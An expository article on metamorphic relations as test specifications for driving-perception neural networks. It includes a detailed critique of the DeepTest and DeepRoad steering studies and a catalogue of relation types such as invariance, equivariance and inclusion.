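# Metamorphic relations as specifications for machine perception

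## Perception without an answer key, and what a metamorphic relation is

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs on two or more related inputs must compare. Software testers began using these rules in the late 1990s for programs whose individual answers were too hard to check. Engineers now apply them to the neural networks that interpret camera images and laser scans in cars. A typical relation for a steering network is that the steering angle should stay nearly the same when a tester adds fog to the image, which the tester can check without knowing the correct angle.

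### From pixels to angles, classes and boxes

A perception system turns raw sensor data into output that the rest of the machine can act on. The input is usually a camera image, a video or a lidar point cloud, the set of 3D points that a laser scanner measures in one sweep. The output depends on the task. In classification, the system assigns each input a category, such as "stop sign". In regression, it predicts a number. For example, DAVE-2, a neural network that NVIDIA released in 2016, predicts a steering angle from an image from a single front camera. In object detection, the system returns a list of boxes, each around something in the image and labeled with a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian".

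All of these are functions from inputs to outputs, and for most functions in software somebody can write down what the right output is. A sorting program, for example, has to return the same items in ascending order. Nobody has managed to do this for perception. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested three steering networks on camera images of 240 by 320 pixels. A colour image of that size consists of 230,400 numbers between 0 and 255, and no known formula picks out the arrays that show a pedestrian.

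Defining an object in words does not help much. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of a pedestrian, starting from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", but soon has to broaden it to "person" to capture what the engineers actually want. Formal logic is also hard to apply, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), because a logical statement needs predicates and a pixel array supplies none. Defining a pedestrian through legs, a torso and a head would still require defining those parts in pixels.

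So developers specify by example. They collect images, have people label each one with the right answer, and train a network until its outputs mostly match the labels. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) counts the lack of an explicit specification as a virtue of the method, because it makes these networks suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail. The same lack is a problem for people who have to write requirements. The practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) had difficulty specifying requirements up front. They often fell back on scenarios and on the operational design domain, meaning the conditions that the system has to handle. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system with a learned detector, does have written requirements. One of them, given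 in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), is that the detector identify pedestrians within 50 metres "irrespective of their size with respect to the camera". Any human reader understands this, but no test program can check it as written, because it doesn't define which pixels are a pedestrian.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. The term goes back to the computer scientist William Howden in 1978. The ground truth is the correct output for an input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat it as an oracle that always gives the right answer, but say that people can know it only in the most trivial cases. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one takes too many resources.

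In perception, human labels usually stand in for the ground truth, but drawing each box by hand takes time and labour. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which concerns cars that pool their sensor data, gives this as the reason for turning to metamorphic relations. Labels also exist only for recorded scenes. If all the footage shows a highway in sunshine, there is no recorded answer for the same highway in heavy snow. According to *AutoMT* (2025), real traffic is also too complex for anyone to list the expected outcomes in advance.

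Learned systems are hard to test not only because of cost but also because the correct answer may be unknown. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) cites an old remark by the testing researchers Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write such programs if the correct answer were known. Better networks have not removed the problem, which *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes as a major bottleneck for driving systems.

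### Testing with pairs of inputs

Metamorphic testing was originally meant to make further use of tests that a program had passed. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers usually paid no more attention to these tests, although the tests might still hold useful information. They proposed building new tests from the passed ones, and saw that this would also work where no oracle exists.

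One of their examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations and has a bug in one initial value. Given a system of three equations, it returns the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3), which anyone can confirm by substituting the numbers into the equations. But when the tester swaps the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reports that there is none. Checking the original output by substitution might never have exposed the bug.

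Another example, closer to perception, is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Nobody can practically confirm that the path it returns is the shortest, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the size of the network. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from *a* to *b* must equal the shortest distance from *b* to *a*, so running the program in both directions and comparing the distances can catch some errors.

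The usual textbook example is the sine function, for which sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*) for every *x*. Suppose a tester has a program for sine and no table to check it against. The program returns 0.6442 for 0.7, and the tester then runs it on −0.7. If it returns −0.6442, the relation holds. If it returns −0.6431, the tester knows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, without knowing the correct value of either. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) uses the relation sin(*x*) = sin(180° − *x*) in the same way. A program that returns 0.8415 for 57.3° and 0.8402 for 122.7° violates this relation and has therefore failed.

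They also describe an experiment with a faulty sine program. It gave correct outputs for 0, 30, 45, 60 and 90 degrees, whose sines are well known, so an ordinary test on those angles would have passed it. The researchers then used ten relations to build further tests from the same five angles. The relation sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*) failed for three of the angles. Another relation failed for all five, and two, including sin(*x* + 360°) = sin(*x*), failed for none. The choice of relations therefore matters a good deal. Passing a single one is weak evidence that a program is correct, since a program that just returned *x* would satisfy sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*) for every angle.

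The method has since gained acceptance. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls it the only new testing method to enter an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in two decades, though the team includes Chen himself and so is not neutral.

### The general form

Call the function *f*. The source input *x* is the original image, video or point cloud from which a test starts. A transformation *T* turns it into the follow-up input *T*(*x*). A metamorphic relation then has the form

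for every source input *x* and every transformation *T* in a stated set, *R*( *f*(*x*), *f*(*T*(*x*)) ) holds,

where *R* is a condition on the two outputs. For sine, *T*(*x*) is −*x*, and *R* requires one output to be the negative of the other. For a steering network, *T* might add fog, and *R* might require the two angles to lie within a degree of each other. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang and colleagues write the special case in which *R* is an equation: *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *S*(*f*(*x*)), where *S* is the change that the tester expects in the output. For the sine relation *S* flips the sign, and for a steering angle that should not move, *S* does nothing.

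*R* can be an inequality as well as an equation. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. A tester can check this without knowing how many pages on the web match the query.

The formal definition in *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) is wider still. It allows two or more inputs, and the follow-up input may depend on the output for the source input. For example, if a program returns a shortest path from *a* to *b* that runs through *c*, the tester can run it again for *a* to *c* and *c* to *b*, and the two lengths must add up to the original one. The definition excludes properties of a single input. The sine of any number lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 1.3 must be wrong, but this property is not a metamorphic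 relation because it can be checked on one input alone.

### One test, from source input to verdict

Segura and colleagues describe a three-step procedure in which the tester constructs the relation, obtains source inputs, then runs the pairs and compares the outputs. In an example with invented numbers, the tester of a steering network first writes down a relation: the source image must show a road in clear weather, the transformation adds light fog, and the two steering angles may differ by at most 1 degree. Clear weather is a precondition, since adding fog to an already foggy picture might hide the road altogether. The 1 degree is the tolerance, the largest difference that still satisfies the relation.

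Next the tester takes a frame from a recorded drive, and the network returns 4.0 degrees to the left. A program adds the fog, and the network returns 4.6 degrees to the left for the foggy frame. The difference is 0.6 degrees, so the relation holds. On another frame the network returns 4.0 degrees without fog and 1.5 degrees with it, and this difference of 2.5 degrees violates the relation. Nobody labelled either frame, and a computer can repeat the procedure on thousands of frames without supervision.

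The tester still does not know whether 4.0 degrees was the right angle for either road. Both outputs in the passing pair might be wrong by the same amount, and the tester cannot tell from the violation which output in the failing pair is wrong.

Subtraction is enough to compare two angles. For two boxes, engineers use intersection over union (IoU), the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If two 10-by-10-pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 5 pixels, they share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so their IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not touch score 0. For a series of angles, a common measure is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences. Differences of 1 and 3 degrees give (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones. Developers normally compute both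 measures between a network's output and a human label, but in a metamorphic test the output for the source input can replace the label.

### The same relation as a requirement and as a test

An engineer can use the fog relation as a requirement or as a test. The requirement is that the angle must not move by more than 1 degree for any clear-weather road image and any fog up to a certain density. Testing covers only the pairs of images that somebody ran. One genuine violation refutes the requirement, but as Chen and colleagues state in their 2018 review, the absence of violations doesn't show that a program satisfies the relation for all inputs.

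For small programs, a proof can show that a metamorphic relation holds for every input. In their 2004 paper, Chen and colleagues describe a program that returns the median of three numbers. The median should not depend on the order of the numbers. Swapping the first two numbers and swapping the last two can together produce every order, so only those two relations need proof, and symbolic analysis of the code can prove both.

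For perception, it is hard even to state which inputs a requirement covers. The general formula in *CAMUS* (2019) has a question mark where the set of inputs should be. Every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a common workaround: applying the requirement to a small region around each training input. This defines the inputs precisely, but training sets contain thousands to hundreds of millions of items, far too many to write into a specification directly. Testing partly avoids this difficulty because it can start from real recordings.

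A metamorphic relation removes the need to define a pedestrian. SMIRK's size requirement can become a statement about pairs of images: if the detector finds a pedestrian in the source image, it must still find that pedestrian when they appear somewhat smaller. The engineer then has to describe a change in size, which is far easier than describing a person in pixels. However, the new requirement doesn't cover pedestrians the detector missed in the source image.

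### When a violation shows a fault

In the 2018 definition, a metamorphic relation is a necessary property of the target function, so a program that breaks the relation is not computing that function. This inference is sound only if the relation holds for the correct function. A short proof shows that it does for sine, but the shortest-path relation does not always hold. Chen and colleagues noted in 1998 that swapping start and destination is not valid in a directed graph, where links may run only one way. In a city with one-way streets, the way back can be longer than the way out, so a correct route planner would violate the relation, and a tester who had overlooked the one-way streets would report a fault that does not exist.

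Relations for perception seldom have a proof. The claim that the right steering angle is the same in rain as in sunshine is a judgement about roads and driving, and it is reasonable within limits. Zhang and colleagues found strict equality too strong for their steering networks because a small change of angle can still be safe, so they accepted any difference within an error bound.

A necessary property may also not be sufficient, so a program can satisfy every relation on the list and still be wrong. Even so, a few relations seem to catch most detectable faults in conventional software. Chen and colleagues cite a study of six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations per program revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect. There is little basis for expecting the same figure for perception. Experiments of this kind usually plant faults in a working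 program and use the original as the oracle, and no one has a pedestrian detector reliable enough to serve as the oracle.

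## Steering under simulated rain, fog and snow: DeepTest and DeepRoad

The fog relation for steering networks goes back to two early studies. DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) altered camera images with standard image-processing filters and looked for wrong steering angles. DeepRoad (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network to turn images of sunny roads into rainy and snowy ones. Both studies tested entries from a 2016 competition by Udacity, an online education company, to predict a human driver's steering angle from camera images. Those networks and their error counts are long out of date, but the rules for counting errors are still instructive, partly because DeepTest does not count errors by the relation it starts from.

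### Three networks and nine transformations

Tian and colleagues chose Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, the entries that had come second, third and sixth, because all three ran on the software library that DeepTest supported. Epoch is a single convolutional network, which slides small filters across one image at a time. Chauffeur uses a convolutional network to reduce each image to 100 numbers and a recurrent network to predict the steering angle from the numbers for the last 100 images. Rambo merges three convolutional networks and takes as input the differences among three consecutive images. The angle can reach 25 degrees to either side, and the networks output it as a number between −1 and 1.

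DeepTest uses nine image transformations. It brightens an image by adding a constant of 10 to 100 to every pixel value, and raises the contrast by multiplying every value by 1.2 to 3.0. It also shifts the image by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, enlarges it 1.5 to 6 times, slants it, or rotates it by 3 to 30 degrees. It blurs images with four kinds of filter, and simulates fog and rain by stacking several Adobe Photoshop filters.

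### The search for new combinations

DeepTest can also combine transformations. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the tool searches for those that raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates. A neuron is one computing unit of the network, and it counts as active when its output exceeds 0.2 after being scaled against the rest of its layer. Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage in ordinary software, the share of a program's code that the tests run.

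DeepTest's search applies two randomly chosen transformations to a source image and runs the result through the network. If this activates a neuron that no earlier test had activated, DeepTest keeps the new image, prioritizes those two transformations and continues altering the image. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another image. In Chauffeur's convolutional network, 100 source images activated 46% of the neurons. Applying single transformations to them produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75%, while the search reached 88% with only 254 images. In one of Rambo's three networks, the source images alone activated 97% of the neurons, so the search could add little.

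Tian and colleagues justified the measure by showing that coverage varied with the steering angle. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. With so many images, even these weak correlations were statistically significant.

Later studies mostly undermined neuron coverage. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, a survey by Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), reports an experiment in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly all of a digit classifier's neurons but left many of its errors undiscovered. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage-driven tools had found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, images altered on purpose to fool a network, and not because of the coverage itself. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that test suites with higher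 neuron coverage detected fewer defects and contained images that were less natural. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), set out to replicate an experiment in which a coverage-driven method had done worse than one that followed the network's gradients, both at uncovering defects and at improving robustness.

However, Yan et al. (2020) compared a range of coverage measures and concluded that structural and non-structural ones complement each other and can be useful in some settings. The kind of input seems to matter. Aghababaeyan et al. (2023) report in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* that several studies found coverage rose with the number of adversarial inputs in a test set but had no significant correlation with the number of natural images that a network misclassified. Researchers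 have proposed replacements, but these are disputed too. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the score of one recent measure can depend on the order of the tests.

These doubts concern the claim that a search guided by neuron coverage explores a network's behaviour systematically. The errors that DeepTest reported are still errors, because how the tool arrived at an image doesn't change whether the steering angle is wrong.

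### The stated relation and the counting rule

Tian and colleagues begin with a relation that needs no labels. If a network predicts one angle for the source image and another for the transformed image, the two angles should be identical. They immediately call this too strict, since a car can safely steer a little more or less than it did, and a strict rule would produce many false alarms. The obvious remedy is to allow a small difference between the two angles. They chose a different one:

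(*y* − *f*(*T*(*x*)))² ≤ λ × MSE

Here *y* is the human label for the source image, *f*(*T*(*x*)) is the angle the network predicts for the follow-up image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error against the human labels on the source images. The multiplier λ sets how far a single prediction's squared error may exceed this average. With λ = 5, the squared error on a foggy image may be up to five times the average on clear images.

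In this rule, DeepTest compares the network's steering angle for the foggy image with the driver's angle on the clear road. This tests the network against ground truth, using the label from the clear image. It depends on truth preservation, the assumption that the transformation leaves the correct output unchanged, which here means that the driver would have steered the same way in fog. The rule doesn't use the network's output for the particular source image, so it is not a metamorphic relation in the general form, which compares two outputs of the network.

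Each rule can accept a prediction that the other rejects. Suppose that the driver held the wheel straight, at 0 degrees, and that each rule allows a difference of up to 8 degrees. A network that predicts 10 degrees for both the clear and the foggy image satisfies the label-free relation but breaks the counting rule. Another network predicts 6 degrees left for the clear image and 6 degrees right for the foggy one. This 12-degree change violates the label-free relation, but the counting rule accepts the foggy prediction because it is only 6 degrees from the driver's angle.

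Using labels means the rule can catch errors that the network makes on both images, but it also limits the method to footage with a known correct angle. This hardly mattered for the Udacity recordings, which came with the driver's steering angles, but descriptions of DeepTest often omit the limitation. Ben Braiek and Khomh, for example, write that the tool identifies errors without manual labelling, which is true of the relation that Tian and colleagues state first but not of the rule they used to count errors.

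The labels also make one of the paper's checks weaker than it looks. The check compares the network's error on images flagged for breaking the rule with its error on their source images. The rule flags an image when the network's angle is far from the label, so a large gap was almost certain. Tian and colleagues found a mean squared error of 0.41 for the flagged images and 0.035 for their sources, and took this as a sign that the flagged images had a high chance of showing real errors.

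The rule's limit in degrees is uncertain because the paper's error figures can be read in two ways. The paper gives a mean squared error of 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch. If these are squared errors on the scale from −1 to 1, then λ = 5 allows Chauffeur a squared error of 0.30, which corresponds to about 14 degrees. But Udacity ranked the entries by the square root of this error, and the winner scored about 0.05, so the published figures may be roots. Chauffeur's limit would then be only about 3 degrees. On either reading, the least accurate network gets the loosest limit. If the figures are squared errors, as published, an error of 15 degrees breaks the rule for Rambo and Chauffeur but not for Epoch.

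### A filter that depends on the tested network

Some of the nine transformations can change the correct answer. When DeepTest rotates an image by 30 degrees or shifts it by 100 pixels, the road in the picture runs somewhere else, and the driver's original angle may no longer be right. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can define the correct angle for a strongly rotated image automatically. They therefore added a second condition:

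|MSE after the transformation − MSE on the source images| ≤ ε

DeepTest computes the network's average error for each transformation at each setting, for example over all images rotated by 6 degrees. It counts violations at that setting only if the average is within ε of the error on the source images. This condition applies only to simple transformations, which are all those except fog, rain and the combinations from the guided search. The team exempted fog and rain because it assumed they don't change the correct steering angle, and combinations because it could not isolate a single transformation within them.

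The filter removes settings that move the road, but also settings that the network handles badly. The average error can rise because the correct angle changed or because the network failed, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Suppose that a network steers well in normal light but makes large errors on almost every image that DeepTest brightens by 80. Brightening does not change the correct angle, so these are real errors. But they raise the average far above the original error, so DeepTest discards the setting and reports none of them. If the network fails on only a few of the brightened images, the setting passes the filter and those failures are counted.

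With Chauffeur's published error of 0.06, λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, the average squared error under an accepted setting can be at most 0.09, and an image counts as a violation only if its squared error is above 0.30. If more than 30% of the images were violations, they alone would push the average above 0.09. The total therefore excludes any simple transformation on which Chauffeur fails for more than 30% of the images.

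The tests therefore depend partly on the network under test, and may differ among the three networks. The published results list 23 violations on slanted images for Rambo and none for Chauffeur or Epoch. Those two networks either handled slanted images well or did so badly on them that the filter removed those tests.

### What DeepTest counted

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours. Most came from one network in one kind of weather.

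| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

The paper's text swaps the totals for rain and fog. But its tables agree with each other, and the three rain figures in the text (650, 64 and 27) add up to 741.

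Rambo's 4,112 violations in fog make up 65% of the total. Tian and colleagues do not explain why the same network had only 27 in rain, but its input may be the reason. Rambo takes the difference between consecutive images, so if DeepTest draws the same rain streaks over every image, they largely cancel out. Fog lowers the contrast, which makes every difference smaller. This is a guess that nobody seems to have checked.

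These totals are a poor basis for ranking the networks. Epoch has the largest error on ordinary images but the fewest violations, at least partly because its limit is generous. Tian and colleagues also do not state how many foggy and rainy images they tested, so the counts cannot be converted into failure rates.

The totals depend heavily on λ. The next table keeps ε at 0.03.

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Total |
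|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 7 | 89 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 | 4,829 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the violations for simple changes from 23,391 to 3, and those for rain from 6,133 to 63. Violations for fog fall by only about two thirds and those for the guided search by about half, so many of those errors were very large. The counts also depend on the filter threshold ε. At λ = 5, simple changes produce 95 violations when ε is 0.01 and 641 when it is 0.05. The networks are the same in all of these counts. The abstract's claim of "thousands of erroneous behaviors" is true at every λ in the table, but at λ = 10 fog accounts for 2,801 of the 3,464 violations.

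Tian and colleagues also inspected the reported errors by eye and classed 130 of them, about 2%, as false alarms because the network's steering angle was safe. The share was highest for simple changes (27 of 330), followed by the guided search (46 of 820), rain (23 of 741) and fog (34 of 4,448). Tian and colleagues call the check subjective and approximate, though they all agreed on the outcome. They were judging their own tool, and independent reviewers might have accepted more of the angles as safe. The check also doesn't measure how many real errors the rule missed.

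The networks predicted steering angles for recorded images and did not control a car on the road, so DeepTest's statement that many of the errors could lead to fatal crashes is an extrapolation. Training on some of the altered images also reduced the size of Epoch's errors in fog and rain.

### Weather from a generative network

Zhang and colleagues doubted that DeepTest's images were realistic enough for errors on them to count as faults in the network. DeepTest's fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph, whereas real fog thickens with distance. Its rain was a set of lines over a dry scene, without the blur that real rain causes by wetting the windscreen or lens. A simple filter cannot produce a snow-covered road, because the road, trees and verges each need a different texture.

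DeepRoad uses UNIT, an existing neural network that translates images between domains, such as from sunny to snowy roads. UNIT does not need photographs of the same place in both kinds of weather, which would be very hard to collect. It has an encoder for each domain, which compresses an image into a list of numbers, and a generator for each domain, which turns the list back into an image. Both encoders share one space of numbers, so a sunny and a snowy picture of the same scene should ideally produce the same list. To add snow, DeepRoad encodes a sunny image with the sunny encoder and decodes the result with the snowy generator.

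UNIT's training has three objectives. An image that UNIT encodes and decodes within its own domain should come back unchanged. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real snowy images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. An image translated from sunny to snowy and back should match the original, which discourages UNIT from changing the scene along with the weather.

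The sunny images came from two Udacity recordings of highway driving, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames. The team took the snow and rain images from two YouTube videos, one of heavy snow and one of hard rain, using 1,000 frames from each and removing frames in which the wipers crossed the windscreen. All of UNIT's training examples of rain therefore came from a single video. The team found the generated images convincing, but how to judge such images is a separate problem.

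DeepRoad then applies a relation without labels:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*T*(*x*))| ≤ ε

In DeepRoad, the steering angles for a sunny image and its translated version must differ by no more than ε, a limit in degrees that is unrelated to DeepTest's ε. The formula doesn't use a driver's angle, so DeepRoad could run on any sunny footage.

Zhang and colleagues tested Chauffeur again, together with two other Udacity entries, Autumn and Rwightman. They counted the violations for four values of ε.

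| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

As expected, small changes of angle are common and large ones rare for Chauffeur and Rwightman, so their violation counts drop quickly as the limit rises. Rwightman is by far the steadiest network in snow, although both Autumn and Chauffeur had ranked above it in the competition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the relation measures a kind of robustness that the original test images do not reveal. That seems fair, but steadiness is not the same as accuracy, since a network that always predicted 0 degrees would have no violations.

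### Autumn's 5,279 violations in the rain

Autumn's row for rain is odd because the count is the same at all four limits, so every change in angle of more than 10 degrees was also more than 40. On the scale that Tian and colleagues describe for the Udacity data, the angle never exceeds 25 degrees to either side. If Zhang and colleagues used the same scale, a difference of more than 40 degrees requires hard turns in opposite directions in sunshine and rain, or an output outside the normal range. Ordinary steering errors on a rainy highway seem very unlikely to produce 5,279 differences this large and never a change of 15 or 30 degrees.

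Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does worst because it is purely convolutional and doesn't use earlier frames. This fits poorly with their own description of the network. Before Autumn predicts an angle, it estimates how each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame (the optical flow), so it depends on that frame more directly than most networks do.

Autumn's use of optical flow suggests another explanation, though this is an inference and not a finding of the study. UNIT translates each frame separately, and nothing in its training objectives requires a streak of rain or a patch of wet road to look the same in the next frame. Each frame may look like a convincing rainy road on its own, but the texture can flicker when the frames are viewed in sequence. Optical flow would register the flicker as movement, and Autumn would then steer by motion that never took place. The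 violations would be real in the sense that the two outputs differ, but they would come from the translation method and not from any weakness in how Autumn handles rain.

The snow results give some support to this reading, because Autumn's count hardly falls there either, from 11,635 at 10 degrees to 10,239 at 40. A tester could check this by passing the sunny video through UNIT's sunny encoder and sunny generator, which would leave the weather unchanged but still process each frame separately. If Autumn's angles jumped again, rain would not be the cause. Neither version of the paper reports such a test.

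### Turning away unfamiliar images

The conference version of *DeepRoad*, published later in 2018, has the same counts and adds a second component that runs while the car is driving. It compares each camera image with the training images and does not predict an angle if the image is too different, so that the driver can take over. The comparison uses VGGNet, a common image-recognition network. Features from one of its layers describe the image's content, and correlations between features from another layer describe its texture. Zhang and colleagues compressed these into three numbers per image and measured the distance from each new image to its 100 nearest neighbours among 600 training images. The same procedure on raw pixels did not separate rainy and snowy images from the training images.

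With the limit at an average distance of 2.5, the component rejected all of the rainy images and 85% of the snowy ones. It also rejected 21% of the sunny images, which would mean handing control back to the driver that often in good weather. The rainy and snowy test images were real frames from YouTube, while the sunny ones came from the same Udacity project as the training data. The component may therefore have responded to differences in camera or road as much as to the weather. Zhang and colleagues did not run it on the images that UNIT generated, so it provides no evidence that those images resemble real rain. They concede that UNIT can lose trees or cars from a scene, which would threaten the validity of the metamorphic test.

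The new component is also hard to reconcile with the relation, which requires a network to steer in hard rain as it would in sunshine. The component would classify hard rain as a condition the network has not learned to handle, and would stop the network from steering at all. Which behavior is right depends on the conditions the system is meant to cover. If its developers exclude hard rain, an image of hard rain is not a valid input, and even a genuine violation on such an image breaks no requirement.

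## Which perceptual requirements can be written as relations

DeepTest and DeepRoad both start from the idea that a steering angle should stay the same when the input is transformed. A relation can also require the output to change, if the tester knows how the transformation affects the correct answer. Li and colleagues describe six output patterns identified in web services, including equality, subset and difference. Perception needs a slightly different list. The output may have to stay the same, change along with the input, keep everything it contained before, move in only one direction, or agree across a series of frames or tests.

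### Outputs that stay the same or move with the input

Invariance is the simplest form:

|*f*(*T*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ ε

DeepRoad's rule for steering has this form, with ε as the tolerance. A classifier needs no tolerance, because its two outputs either name the same class or they don't. A system with several outputs can have a separate tolerance for each. The position paper *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) proposes one for a car's planned path and another for the objects it detects.

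Equivariance requires the output to change in a known way, *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *S*(*f*(*x*)). When a tester mirrors an image left to right, a left-hand bend becomes a right-hand bend, so the steering angle should change sign:

*f*(mirror(*x*)) = −*f*(*x*)

A network that returns 4.0 degrees to the left for the source image should return about 4.0 degrees to the right for the mirrored one. In object detection, the boxes should move with the image. If the image is 640 pixels wide and a box spans columns 100 to 150, it should span columns 490 to 540 after mirroring. If the tester shifts the original image 20 pixels to the right, the box should span columns 120 to 170. The relation has to exclude any object that the shift pushes over the edge. Some networks satisfy these relations by construction, but most have to learn them.

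### Outputs that may only grow or only shrink

Inclusion means that nothing the system has already detected may disappear:

*D*(*x*) ⊆ *D*(*T*(*x*))

Here *D*(*x*) is the set of detected objects. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for lesions in medical images. If a tester extends the image with an unrelated region, the program should still find every lesion it found before. It may also find new ones in the added region, so equality would be too strict. Testers of Baidu's Apollo driving software applied an inclusion relation to lidar. For camera images, a detector rarely returns exactly the same box twice, so the tester also has to define when two boxes count as the same object, for example when they have the same class and an IoU of at least 0.5.

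An order relation fixes only the direction of a change. Let *d* be the distance at which a detector first reports a pedestrian as the car approaches. Denser fog must not lengthen it:

if *a* ≤ *b*, then *d*(fog of density *b*) ≤ *d*(fog of density *a*)

Testers don't need to know the correct detection distance for either fog density. If the detector reports the pedestrian at 60 metres in light fog and at 75 metres in dense fog, it probably missed a visible pedestrian in the light fog or reported one in the dense fog for the wrong reason.

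Order relations can also specify the timing of a reaction. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Validating Autonomous Driving* (2025), tests emergency braking in a simulator from the Chinese carmaker NIO. In the source scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. In the follow-up scenario, the pedestrian sets off earlier, so the car should brake earlier and still avoid a collision. The tests exposed a fault in the simulator, which reported no collision even though the car braked too late to avoid the pedestrian.

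### Relations across frames and across tests

A relation can use the order of frames in video from a car's camera. If a detector reports a pedestrian in one frame and again two frames later, it should also report the pedestrian in the frame between, unless something blocked the view. The tester does not have to alter any images, because neighbouring frames are already related inputs.

Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique compare a source video with its transformed version by averaging the network's output over a window of frames and requiring the two averages to stay close. Averaging prevents one odd frame from causing a false alarm, but it can hide errors. A network that steers 5 degrees too far left in one frame and 5 too far right in the next has the same average as one that steers correctly in both.

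Sequential relations compare the results of several tests with each other. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) compares light rain with heavy rain instead of comparing each with dry weather. It also compares a red car ahead with a blue one. Such comparisons can catch differences that the separate tests miss. Suppose the network returns a steering angle of 0 degrees for the dry road, 1 degree left for light rain and 1 degree right for heavy rain. With a tolerance of 1 degree, both rainy images pass against the dry one, but they differ from each other by 2 degrees. Comparing only neighbouring steps can miss a large total change. If each of five increases in rain may move the angle by 1 degree, the angle can drift by 5 degrees without a violation.

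Liu and colleagues wrote 75 relations in 18 patterns and ran them on 5,615 images with the old Udacity networks Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn. Changing light rain to medium rain led to violations on 35.3% of the images for Rambo and 10.3% for Autumn. When the change was from light to heavy rain, the rates were 51.5% and 15.1%. Chauffeur was the most sensitive to the colour of the car ahead. Changing the car from red to blue led to violations on 36.0% of the images for Chauffeur, compared with about 5% or less for the other two networks.

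These rates depend on the tolerance. Averaged over all the relations, Chauffeur's rate was 22.0% at the default setting but 0.4% at a tolerance ten times as large. Liu and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the networks behaved worse as the rain got heavier. On images with a car ahead, changing dry weather to light rain produced violations in 30.5% of Chauffeur's tests, compared with 41.8% for medium rain and 34.3% for heavy rain.

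A tester can also chain relations by using the follow-up input of one as the source input of the next. For example, adding fog and then mirroring the image should flip the sign of the original angle, within the tolerance for fog. Li and colleagues report that, in experiments on conventional software, such composite relations were usually more efficient than running the parts separately, though the order matters and some relations cannot be combined.

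### Relations for six perception tasks

The table applies these forms to steering, classification, detection, segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel), depth estimation (assigning a distance to every pixel) and tracking (following each object through a video and giving it the same identity throughout).

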